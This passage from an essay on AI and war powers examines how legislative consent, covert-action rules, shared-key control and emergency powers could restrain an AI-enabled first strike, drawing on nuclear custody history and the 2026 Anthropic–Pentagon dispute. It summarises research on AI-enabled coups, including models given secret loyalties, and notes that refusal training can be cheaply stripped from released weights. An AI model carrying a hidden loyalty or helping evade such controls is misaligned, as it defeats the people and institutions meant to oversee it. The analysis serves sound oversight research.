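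The Bundestag has never refused a government's request to deploy troops, partly because a German chancellor normally commands a majority there. The two are therefore often close to being a single veto player, in Tsebelis's sense. But the vote can still constrain governments, because they avoid asking for what they might not get. In November 2001 Gerhard Schröder had to stake his chancellorship on a vote to send troops to fight terrorism after the 11 September attacks, and won with only two votes to spare.

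In Germany, the government may act first when danger is imminent, but must then seek approval without delay. In February 2011 armed German soldiers flew into Libya to evacuate foreigners from an oil facility, and left the same day. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2015 that the government had not needed a vote afterwards, because the operation had ended before the Bundestag could have influenced it. That reasoning makes sense for a rescue, but applied to AI it would mean that the faster an attack was, the less control parliament would have over it, so long as the government could plausibly claim an emergency. The 2005 act also defines an operation as one in which soldiers are involved in armed action, which fits an attack by software poorly.

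In Britain, Parliament's control over military action rests on custom alone, but a prime minister has still deferred to it. The power to go to war belongs to the Crown, and the prime minister exercises it. After the Commons voted on the Iraq war in 2003, politicians came to accept that it should be able to debate military action beforehand, except in an emergency, and the government acknowledged this convention in 2011. On 29 August 2013 David Cameron asked the Commons to support the principle of military action against Syria, which had used chemical weapons on its own people. The Commons refused by 285 votes to 272, with 30 of Cameron's fellow Conservatives voting against. Cameron accepted the result at once, though he had no legal duty to do so. Two days later Barack Obama, who had been about to order American strikes, announced that he would ask Congress first. Congress never held a final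 vote, and Syria agreed to surrender its chemical weapons under a plan that Russia proposed.

To a foreign government, this was an impressive example of a legislature stopping an attack that the executive wanted, but the precedent did not last. In April 2018 Theresa May joined the missile strikes on Syria without a vote while the Commons was in recess, citing the need for speed and secrecy. Rishi Sunak also joined strikes in Yemen without a vote in January 2024. Any prime minister considering an AI attack could cite the same two reasons as May.

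### When legislatures restrain presidents

Statistical research on American wars suggests that formal rules matter less than which party controls Congress. In a 2005 article and their book *While Dangers Gather* (2007), William Howell and Jon Pevehouse found that since 1945, presidents had used major force less often when the opposing party held more seats in Congress and voted together more consistently. Presidents who faced strong opposition also responded more slowly to crises abroad. They found no such pattern for small operations, and Congress had less influence where the country's strategic interests were greatest.

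Douglas Kriner found in *After the Rubicon* (2010) that American military operations, once begun, tended to be shorter when the opposition party was strong in Congress. Hearings and votes against a war could shorten it even when they had no legal force, because they made continuing politically harder and affected the enemy's expectations about how long the United States would fight. These findings are correlations. Joanne Gowa, however, found in a 1998 study of the years from 1870 to 1992 that the parties' strength in Congress made no difference to how often the United States used force.

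If Howell and Pevehouse are right, a consent requirement protects a rival well only under divided government. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival sees a 30 percent chance that a future president will want to use a decisive advantage against it. If Congress would agree two times in three, and a president it refused would go ahead anyway half the time, the requirement lowers the risk to the rival from 30 percent to 25. A hostile Congress that would agree only one time in three lowers it to 20 percent. That is the most the rival in Patell and Guest's game could tolerate if it would lose 20 by attacking and 100 by being dominated. If presidents always obeyed Congress, the risk would be 20 percent with the first Congress and 10 percent with the hostile one.

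An AI attack also combines the conditions under which Congress has had the least influence. The president's staff might see it as a minor operation, even though the stakes would be as high as any in history. It would not require mobilizing troops or calling up reserves, so lawmakers would have little time or occasion to object. Kriner's findings should reassure the rival even less, because they concern operations that last long enough for Congress to hold hearings.

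### Attacks that Congress learns of afterwards

Lawmakers cannot consent to an operation they do not know about. American law defines covert action as an attempt to influence conditions abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. Under section 3093 of title 50 of the US Code, the president must approve each such action and normally report it to the two congressional intelligence committees before it begins. The committees cannot veto the action, but they can object or try to cut off its funding later.

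Patell and Guest identify three exceptions that weaken even this duty. In "extraordinary circumstances" the president may tell only the Gang of Eight, the party leaders in both houses and the senior members of the intelligence committees. The president may also give no advance notice, provided the committees hear of the action "in a timely fashion" and get an explanation for the delay. After 180 days, the president can continue to withhold the information from the full committees by telling the Gang of Eight that the extraordinary circumstances continue. Patell and Guest warn that Congress could remain uninformed indefinitely.

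The executive branch has interpreted "timely" loosely before. When Ronald Reagan approved the arms sales to Iran in January 1986, he ordered the CIA not to tell Congress, which learned of them ten months later. The Justice Department then argued that the law left the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to notify Congress. Congress tightened the statute in 1991 but kept the word "timely".

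An AI cyberattack by the armed forces might be exempt from these rules. The covert-action law exempts "traditional military activities", and in 2018 Congress decided that these include secret military operations in cyberspace. The defence secretary must notify the defence committees of a sensitive cyber operation, but can wait up to 48 hours after it has happened. If the weapon belongs to a waived Special Access Program, the few lawmakers who know of it cannot tell the colleagues who would have to vote.

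The need for secrecy makes it hard to let Congress decide on an attack. An attack on a command network depends on weaknesses that the target would repair if it learned of them, so a public debate would ruin the plan. This is an advantage for a government trying to reassure its rival, since a president who has to ask openly cannot attack by surprise. But the debate itself could frighten the rival into attacking before the vote. A closed session of Congress would reduce that danger, though it would also remove the visibility that made the rule reassuring.

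### Repairing the law for AI

Patell and Guest propose that Congress require the president to consult it before using force against a foreign state. They prefer a narrow bill because broader ones have failed, but they recognize that the wording could defeat the bill's purpose. The War Powers Consultation Act, which senators proposed in 2014, covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week or that the president expected to last that long. It might not have covered an AI first strike, which might involve no human soldiers and which a president could honestly expect to end within a day.

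Later drafts have come closer. The National Security Powers Act of 2021 would have cut the 60 days to 20 and automatically ended funding for unauthorized operations. It also covered force that the United States applied remotely, intermittently or in any domain, which would have answered Koh's argument about Libya and the salami slicing that followed. But it still applied only to lethal or potentially lethal force. Blinding a rival's early-warning satellites or corrupting its launch codes might kill nobody but would leave the rival as defenceless as a bombing campaign would. A definition that protected the rival would have to be based on an attack's effects, such as whether it disables nuclear forces, the networks that command them or the national leadership.

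At the Brookings seminar, Bridgeman suggested putting smaller reforms into the annual defence bill, including a much shorter clock, a definition of "hostilities" and a right to sue. She thought delaying their effective date might attract votes from both parties, since neither would know which president the reforms would bind. A right to sue would bring the United States closer to the German system and be valuable in a long war. Shortening the clock from 60 days to two would do little against an attack that takes an afternoon.

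For covert action, Patell and Guest suggest replacing "a timely fashion" with a fixed number of days, abolishing the 180-day exception, and informing the armed services and foreign affairs committees when an operation may amount to a use of force. These changes would make an attack harder to hide from Congress but would not let Congress stop one. That would take a more ambitious bill giving Congress an authoritative role in starting a war, which Patell and Guest concede is much less likely to pass than a duty to consult.

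Even when a legislature has consented to the use of force, the executive may interpret that consent too broadly. Congress authorized force against those responsible for the attacks of 11 September 2001, and officials in Trump's first administration suggested that the authorization might cover Iran because some members of al-Qaeda had dealings there. In 2020 the administration cited the 2002 authorization for war in Iraq when it killed an Iranian general, Qassem Soleimani. Congress repealed the Iraq authorization only in late 2025. Presidents have also treated votes to fund a war as permission to fight it. A rival would therefore have reason to distrust any standing permission to use AI weapons, and should check whether each authorization names a target and has an end date.

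### Approving a model and consenting to its use

Several bills before Congress would require the government's permission for advanced AI, but they have a different purpose. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, proposed in 2026, would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. An earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful systems to the Department of Energy for testing before they reach the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Representative Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 and has since revised it. The July version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It would let the Commerce Department suspend a model's deployment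 by emergency order, as Whitford (2026) reported in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*.

In each case an executive agency would check or stop a private company. An authorization requirement would instead make the executive ask Congress for consent. The agency would approve a model once, before the public could use it, whereas Congress would have to consent to each attack or each kind of attack. A system that the Pentagon used only internally might never need approval for release, and a model that passed every safety test could still help to disarm China.

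Government control over releases could even make a rival more nervous. Washington already exercises such control informally. The Center for American Progress writes that OpenAI limited the launch of new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. Such delays may be wise, because they give defenders time to fix the weaknesses that a new model can find. But China could see them as periods in which only the American government and its chosen partners have a powerful system. A law that made release depend on federal approval would make such periods routine, without setting rules for what the government may do with the system in the meantime.

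## Requiring several parties to agree before a system is used

Congress is too slow to vote on an attack that takes only an afternoon, and it can't vote on one it doesn't know about. Multi-party control restricts use of the system itself, because each person or institution that must agree holds something the operators need, such as a code, a signature or the only copy of the model. A president planning a surprise attack would have to tell these people about it and persuade enough of them to agree. How much this reassures a rival depends on what the holders control access to, who they are, how many must agree, and whether the government could act without them.

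### What the keys unlock

The law could require outside consent before a company trains a model, teaches it to refuse some requests, copies it to a customer's computers or replaces it with a newer version. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that regulators might one day have to approve each of the largest training runs in advance, as they already approve rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. They could also decide whether the company may release the finished model. The company would then need the government's consent, but a foreign rival is worried about the government's own intentions.

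Controlling the removal of a model's safeguards would reassure the rival more. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the model specification, the developer's document on how its models should behave. The government would let as few people as possible use a version without this guarantee, would monitor and audit any removal, and would change the specification only through a public process. They expect this to cause little friction. But developers can't yet make models refuse requests reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. The keys would therefore have to control the weights or the computers that run them.

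Inventions are harder to control with locks. If an AI system designs a sensor that can find submarines, the navy can build the sensor without running the system again. Patell and Guest point out that a full guarantee might have to cover whatever the systems help to invent, which could also block useful research. A narrower rule could require the holders' consent for any operation against another state's nuclear forces, whether it used an AI system or a weapon designed by one. But that would mean fitting a lock to each new weapon.

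The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to divide a digital key among several people. Software can split a key into five pieces so that any four can be used to rebuild it, while three reveal nothing about it. The method can't show whether the four holders acted freely, or whether somebody kept a copy of the unlocked model.

### How many holders, and how independent

Suppose five people hold keys, and each would approve a particular misuse, such as an unprovoked attack, with a probability of 0.3. If they decide independently, the probability that all five approve is 0.3⁵, or 0.002, and the probability that exactly four approve is 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7, or 0.028. A rule that requires four of the five therefore allows the misuse 3 percent of the time. The table compares this rule with others, and also shows how often each rule would allow a legitimate use that any given holder would approve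 with a probability of 0.9.

| Approvals required | Misuse allowed, holders independent | Misuse allowed, holders act as one bloc half the time | Legitimate use allowed, holders independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 23% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 17% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 15% | 59% |

The middle column assumes that half the time all five holders act as a bloc, perhaps because they belong to the president's party. The bloc approves the misuse with a probability of 0.3, so the risk under a four-of-five rule is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.03, or about 0.17. That is slightly worse than a three-of-five rule with independent holders. Adding holders barely helps. With ten holders, eight of whom must agree, the risk is still about 0.15, almost all of it from the bloc. The holders' independence therefore matters more than their number, as Tsebelis's work on veto players would suggest.

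A president could also appoint a bloc of loyalists. If two of the five always say yes, the four-of-five rule requires only two of the other three to agree, and the risk rises from 3 percent to 22 percent.

Holders who are independent of the president may still make the same mistake if they all read the same intelligence report. Suppose the president's secret evidence makes an unprovoked attack look defensive and raises each holder's chance of approving it from 0.3 to 0.6. The attack would then pass the four-of-five rule about a third of the time, even if the holders never speak to one another. To reduce this risk, at least some of them would need their own analysts or the right to question the people who collected the evidence.

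Requiring unanimity would block a legitimate use 41 percent of the time. A government that expected this would build a way around the approval requirement, and a bypass can do more harm than a badly chosen voting rule. For the rival that sees a 30 percent chance that a future president will want to use a decisive advantage against it, four-of-five approval with independent holders lowers the risk to about 1 percent if the president accepts a refusal. If the president would go ahead anyway half the time, the risk falls only to 15 percent. If the president can't bypass the holders but they act as a bloc half the time, the risk is 5 percent. The rival therefore gains more from an approval requirement that nobody can bypass than from perfectly independent holders.

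### Nuclear keys

Most practical experience with shared control comes from nuclear weapons. Under the American two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. In an underground missile control centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule protects against an unstable or disloyal officer, but the Air Force trains both officers to carry out any authentic order. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, a trainee missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

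The permissive action links that lock American warheads began partly as a response to poor control over weapons in Europe. In December 1960, members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases and found a lone American sentry guarding allied aircraft that were ready to take off with American nuclear bombs. John F. Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962. The military did not always welcome such controls. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, wrote that for years Strategic Air Command had set the unlocking code on its Minuteman missiles to all zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

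An extra person can matter a great deal if that person is free to refuse. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. One crew member said the captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and that Vasily Arkhipov, a more senior staff officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. Other veterans dispute how close the captain came to firing. If the story is right, Arkhipov made the difference because he was judging whether to attack at all, whereas American missile officers judge only whether an order is genuine.

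The US president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, even if no one has attacked the United States. The defence secretary and the generals may advise against it, and officers may refuse an illegal order, but the law does not require anyone else to agree. During Richard Nixon's last days in office in 1974, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on an unusual order from the White House. He had no clear authority to do this, and a foreign government could not have known about the instruction.

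The Thor missiles that the United States stationed in Britain from 1959 to 1963 were under stricter shared control. The two governments agreed to decide jointly on any launch. A British officer held the key that launched the missile, and an American officer held the key that armed its warhead. Neither government could dismiss the other's officer, so each had a real veto, but only over these 60 missiles. The United States could still have attacked the Soviet Union with its own bombers and submarines without Britain's agreement. Similarly, a government that has to share control of one AI model could use another.

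### Custody rules and Soviet fears of Germany

Custody rules once helped to reassure a rival. In the mid-1960s, Moscow would not accept a Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that might let West Germany obtain nuclear weapons through NATO. West Germany already hosted American bombs for its aircraft to carry in a war, and Washington was promoting a joint NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews. William Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, recounts how American negotiators used US custody rules to answer Moscow's fears. American personnel kept control of the warheads in peacetime, and American law forbade giving them to another country.

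The Soviet Union eventually accepted NATO's existing arrangements, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. It prohibits nuclear-armed states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. In this case, a rival gave some weight to a domestic law about who controls the weapons. The law was credible because the United States had its own reasons to keep nuclear weapons out of German control and had forbidden such transfers since 1946, long before the talks.

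The United States also gave Moscow something more tangible by dropping the joint fleet. But the assurance was limited, because Washington told its allies that the treaty would no longer bind them once there was a decision to go to war. The larger difference from AI is that these rules reassured Moscow about Germany but did not stop the United States from using the weapons itself. An AI leader could probably reassure a rival in the same way if the rival feared that an ally, a company or a rogue general might get hold of the leader's systems. Reassuring the rival about the leader's own government would need a key holder whom that government does not command.

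### When an attack needs fewer people

Even when no rule requires others to agree, a leader who wants to do something outrageous has usually needed many people to help. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev, and the coup collapsed after commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament building. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group could take over a country without those people's cooperation.

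They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace military and government staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone inside a company could give its models a secret loyalty, which would persist as the models spread through the armed forces and helped train later models. Or a few people could keep to themselves a system far better than any other at planning, hacking or designing weapons, and use it before anyone else has a comparable one.

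Much of the reasoning about seizures of power at home also applies to attacks abroad. A conventional first strike involves pilots, planners, lawyers and supply officers, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist. An attack that AI systems planned and carried out might involve only the people who started it. A legal requirement that several parties agree before a system is used would restore some of the resistance that staff used to provide. Citizens who feared their own government would have a reason to support this requirement.

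It is uncertain how soon this will matter. Armed forces adopt new systems slowly, and for years people will still have to guard data centres, maintain aircraft and occupy territory. People outside a plot may also have AI systems that help them detect and resist it. But cyberattacks already need few people, so shared control is probably most urgent for systems that can carry them out.

Davidson and colleagues' report recommends that governments buy AI from several suppliers, so that no single company can corrupt the whole military. But a government with several suppliers can drop any one that refuses a request, which makes a company's veto as a key holder nearly worthless unless every supplier has to impose the same limit.

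### Who could hold a key

Executive branch officials are the easiest parties to appoint and to remove. A statute could allow the president to dismiss them only for misconduct, but in 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several agencies who had that protection, and the Supreme Court let the dismissals take effect while the lawsuits continued. Career officers may be braver than political appointees, but they also work for the president.

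Members of Congress would be more independent, at least when the other party controls one of the houses, but the Constitution makes it difficult to give them keys. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* in 1986 that Congress may not give executive powers to an official it can remove, and a court would probably object even more to a legislator who personally approved military operations. Congress could still require a full vote before the keys would work, but this would cause delays.

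Federal judges have jobs for life, and American law already relies on them to approve secret surveillance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved almost 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012 and rejected 11. Defenders of the court reply that the government often changes or withdraws a weak application before the court can reject it. Even so, the judges usually hear only the government's side, so they can end up sharing its mistakes. They also have little experience of deciding whether an attack is justified, so they might defer to the president.

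Allied governments are the only key holders that a president can neither dismiss nor prosecute. Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies train frontier models together at highly secure facilities. Belfield thinks such a partnership could be less adversarial and less prone to misuse than a project run by big technology companies or a single state. Agreements with adversaries would come in the last phase. An ally within range of Chinese missiles would have good reason to refuse to approve a reckless attack. But the United States could seize data centres on its own soil, so an ally's key would be convincing only if something essential stayed on the ally's territory. Washington would also have to give foreign governments a veto over its most valuable technology. Belfield expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades to build.

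Hardware could make any of these vetoes harder to bypass. Engineers have proposed chips with built-in mechanisms to limit the AI systems running on them, and such a chip might also check that the required key holders had approved a task. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could need "several years" more development. They also discuss "active shields", weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. An active shield would need no key holders, but its designers would have to define an attack precisely enough for a machine to recognize one. Neither idea would restrict chips and weapons that lack these mechanisms, so a rival would want to know how many of those the leader had kept.

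### Evaluators who can look but not stop

Since October 2026, outsiders have been working inside two leading American AI companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, much the same access as its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

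Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Their access is similar, but a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to stop what it is doing. The METR staff have no power to block the use of a model. If they found that a company was preparing an unrestricted model for an attack on another country, they could try to report it, but the company could carry on. Their access also depends on agreements with the companies and doesn't extend to what the Pentagon does with a model on its own classified networks.

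Evaluators could still support shared control. Key holders need someone other than the president to tell them what a system can do, and evaluators with inside knowledge of a model could do that. They might also discover a secret loyalty of the kind that Davidson and colleagues fear. Because evaluators publish their findings, a foreign government can read them, unlike a classified briefing to Congress.

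### Anthropic and the Pentagon

When Anthropic refused in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, it acted much like a key holder. The facts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do for surveillance.

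The Pentagon objected partly on principle. At a meeting on 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep compromised technology out of government systems.

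The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon was using the model, so the company might never have known about a secret violation. The military version of Claude recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the system could not block anything.

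The terms also did little for foreign countries, since they expressly permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Even if Anthropic's veto had worked perfectly, it would have done almost nothing for a Chinese official worried about an attack on China's nuclear command network.

The government also treated a question from Anthropic as evidence that the company was unreliable. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, which helped to justify the designation. Michael cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports connected with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, but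 Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Under shared control, a party whose agreement is required has to be able to ask what the system will be used for.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the narrower of the two laws. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported on 25 September that the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit had upheld the designation under the broader law, from 2018, by two votes to one.

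According to Bot Mutiny, the majority read that law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny the government its use, whatever the motive. Anthropic said it had no remote off switch for Claude. The majority answered that the company shapes the model's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at sabotage and deception and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

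*Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, saying that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases.

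Even a complete victory in court would not let Anthropic block the military's use of AI. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move was nearly complete. The switch took more than half a year, but the delay did not restrain the military. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that the Pentagon required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months in the meantime.

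One serious objection is that a company should not have such a veto at all. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. But Thayer argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system leaves the military unsure whether the system will be available when needed. Voters also can't remove a company's executives. A veto created by statute would answer much of this objection, because elected lawmakers would choose who holds it and which uses are forbidden, and commanders would know both in advance. If the statute applied to every supplier, the Pentagon could not escape it by changing companies.

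Foreign governments could see the dispute as evidence against the belief that American AI companies are simply an arm of the state, since Anthropic defied the Pentagon in public and suffered heavily for it. But they could also see that the government got what it wanted from other companies, because several American companies sell models of similar strength. If one company were far ahead of the rest, as it might be when a decisive advantage was close, its refusal would matter much more. The government would then be more tempted to compel it to cooperate. At the February meeting, Hegseth had already threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

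## How emergency powers set limits aside

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, is one of several ways an American president can act despite a domestic limit. Congress has granted many powers in advance for emergencies. A president can also claim that the Constitution permits an action, get government lawyers to approve it, or ignore a law that nobody can enforce in court. A rival relying on a law against AI attacks would want to know who could stop each kind of override, and whether they could do it in time.

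| Route of override | What starts it | Who can stop it | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared national emergency | The president's declaration | Congress, with two-thirds of both houses after a veto | Border wall: 23 months, until the next president ended it |
| Emergency economic powers | A declaration that names an unusual foreign threat | The courts, or Congress as above | Tariffs: about a year |
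| Defense Production Act | A finding that an order serves national defence | The courts, or Congress by letting the act expire | No comparable AI case |
| Claim of constitutional power | The president's order | The courts, if someone it harms can sue | Steel mills: 55 days |
| Legal opinion inside the executive | A request from the White House or an agency | Later government lawyers | Interrogation opinion: 22 months |
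| Non-compliance | A decision not to follow or enforce the law | Often nobody | TikTok law: about a year, until a sale |

### Powers that Congress grants in advance

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare an emergency but doesn't define one. A declaration unlocks well over a hundred special powers in other laws. It lasts a year, and the president can renew it indefinitely. Congress could at first end an emergency by a vote of both houses, but since *Chadha* it has needed a resolution that the president can veto.

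That veto decided the fight over Donald Trump's border wall. In February 2019 Congress offered $1.375 billion for barriers, but Trump wanted $5.7 billion. On 15 February he declared an emergency over what his proclamation, quoted by Weitzman (2021), called a "border security and humanitarian crisis". He told reporters that day, "I didn't need to do this", but said he wanted to build faster. The declaration allowed the Pentagon to take $3.6 billion from 127 military construction projects. The House voted to end the emergency by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him. Both chambers voted again in September to end the emergency, Trump vetoed that resolution too, and the Senate failed to override him. The emergency lasted until Joe Biden took office in January 2021.

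The power Trump used covers only military construction, so a president could not use it to fund an attack. But a president might be able to use it to build data centres on military bases after Congress had refused to fund them.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 requires slightly more than a declaration. As the US Supreme Court explained in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad, and may then block or regulate dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. Presidents have found this requirement easy to meet. Dozens of emergencies under the act are still in force, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979.

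In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to tax imports from almost every country. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point. Small businesses and twelve states sued. The government argued that no court could review the declarations, which would have left a veto-proof majority in Congress as the only check. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the act does not authorize tariffs, without deciding whether the emergencies were genuine.

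The Court stopped one method of imposing tariffs after a year, but the president pursued the same goal by others. According to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the administration imposed replacement tariffs of 10 percent under a different law within hours, though these could last only 150 days without Congress's approval. Wiseman (2026), in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*, reported in July that officials were preparing longer-lasting tariffs under another part of the same law, and that trade lawyers expected them to succeed. The government did obey the ruling. Monthly tariff revenue fell from a peak of $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March, and importers began to get refunds, although Law360's *Next Phase Of IEEPA Refund System 'Temporarily Delayed'* reported that the customs agency had put off the next stage.

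A rival should be careful about taking comfort from this case. The importers could sue because they had paid the tariffs, but a foreign government under AI attack would have no such claim in an American court. The government also conceded that presidents have no tariff power of their own in peacetime, whereas every modern president has claimed some power to use force. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the rule that Congress must clearly authorize very large powers also applies to emergency laws, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. Brett Kavanaugh, one of the three dissenters, would have exempted foreign affairs from the rule.

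The main power in the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president require companies to accept government orders needed for national defence and fill them first, even without a declared emergency. Wilful refusal can bring up to a year in prison. A company can challenge an order in court, and Congress could let the act expire, since most of it needs periodic renewal. In October 2023 Biden used the act to make developers of the most powerful AI models report their safety tests, an order Trump revoked in January 2025. No court has decided whether the act could force a company to remove a model's safeguards. If it could, a developer that held one of the keys to a system might lose its veto through a single order.

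These three laws would help a president prepare for an attack on another country by securing resources, including computers, models and the cooperation of companies. None of them authorizes such an attack or cancels a ban on it. To order the attack despite a ban, the president would need a constitutional argument.

### Claims of constitutional power

Harry Truman tried such an argument in 1952, during the Korean War. Steelworkers planned to strike on 9 April, and the night before, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to keep supplying the troops. No statute allowed this, and Congress had considered and rejected a similar power in 1947. The companies sued immediately. On 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six to three. He returned the mills, and the steelworkers went on strike.

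In a separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. A president who ordered AI attacks despite a clear statute against them would be in that position, which is a good legal reason to pass such a statute. In 2026 Roberts quoted Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

But Jackson was writing about factories in Ohio and Pennsylvania, and he added that he would give a president the widest latitude in commanding forces "turned against the outside world", as they would be in an AI attack. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court for the first time upheld a president's open defiance of a statute on foreign affairs. The dispute concerned only whether the passports of Americans born in Jerusalem could name Israel, but it gave executive lawyers a precedent. Almost nobody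 disputes that a president may repel an attack without waiting for Congress, so a president who wanted to ignore a ban would try to describe an AI attack as defence.

### Opinions written inside the executive

Presidents seldom have to make these arguments themselves, because the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel writes opinions that the rest of the executive branch normally treats as binding. Nobody argues the other side before the office, and it can keep an opinion secret for years.

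In August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion on the federal law that makes torture abroad a crime. It concluded, among other things, that the law could not constitutionally apply to interrogations the president had ordered as commander in chief. The opinion leaked in June 2004, and the office's new head, Jack Goldsmith, withdrew it the same month. In 2009 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute interrogators who had relied on its advice in good faith.

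A similar opinion could seriously weaken an AI ban, which would rely partly on subordinates' fear of later prosecution. A technician, or a key holder inside the executive, would have much less to fear after reading an official opinion that the ban did not apply.

Government lawyers sometimes refuse. In March 2004 Goldsmith and the acting attorney general, James Comey, would not approve part of a secret surveillance programme. George W. Bush renewed it without them, then agreed to changes when they and the FBI director prepared to resign. The dispute took days, far less time than a lawsuit, but the programme had already been running for more than two years under an earlier legal opinion. Presidents can also choose the legal advice they prefer. In 2011 Barack Obama followed the State Department rather than the Office of Legal Counsel on whether US operations in Libya counted as "hostilities".

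### Laws that nobody enforces

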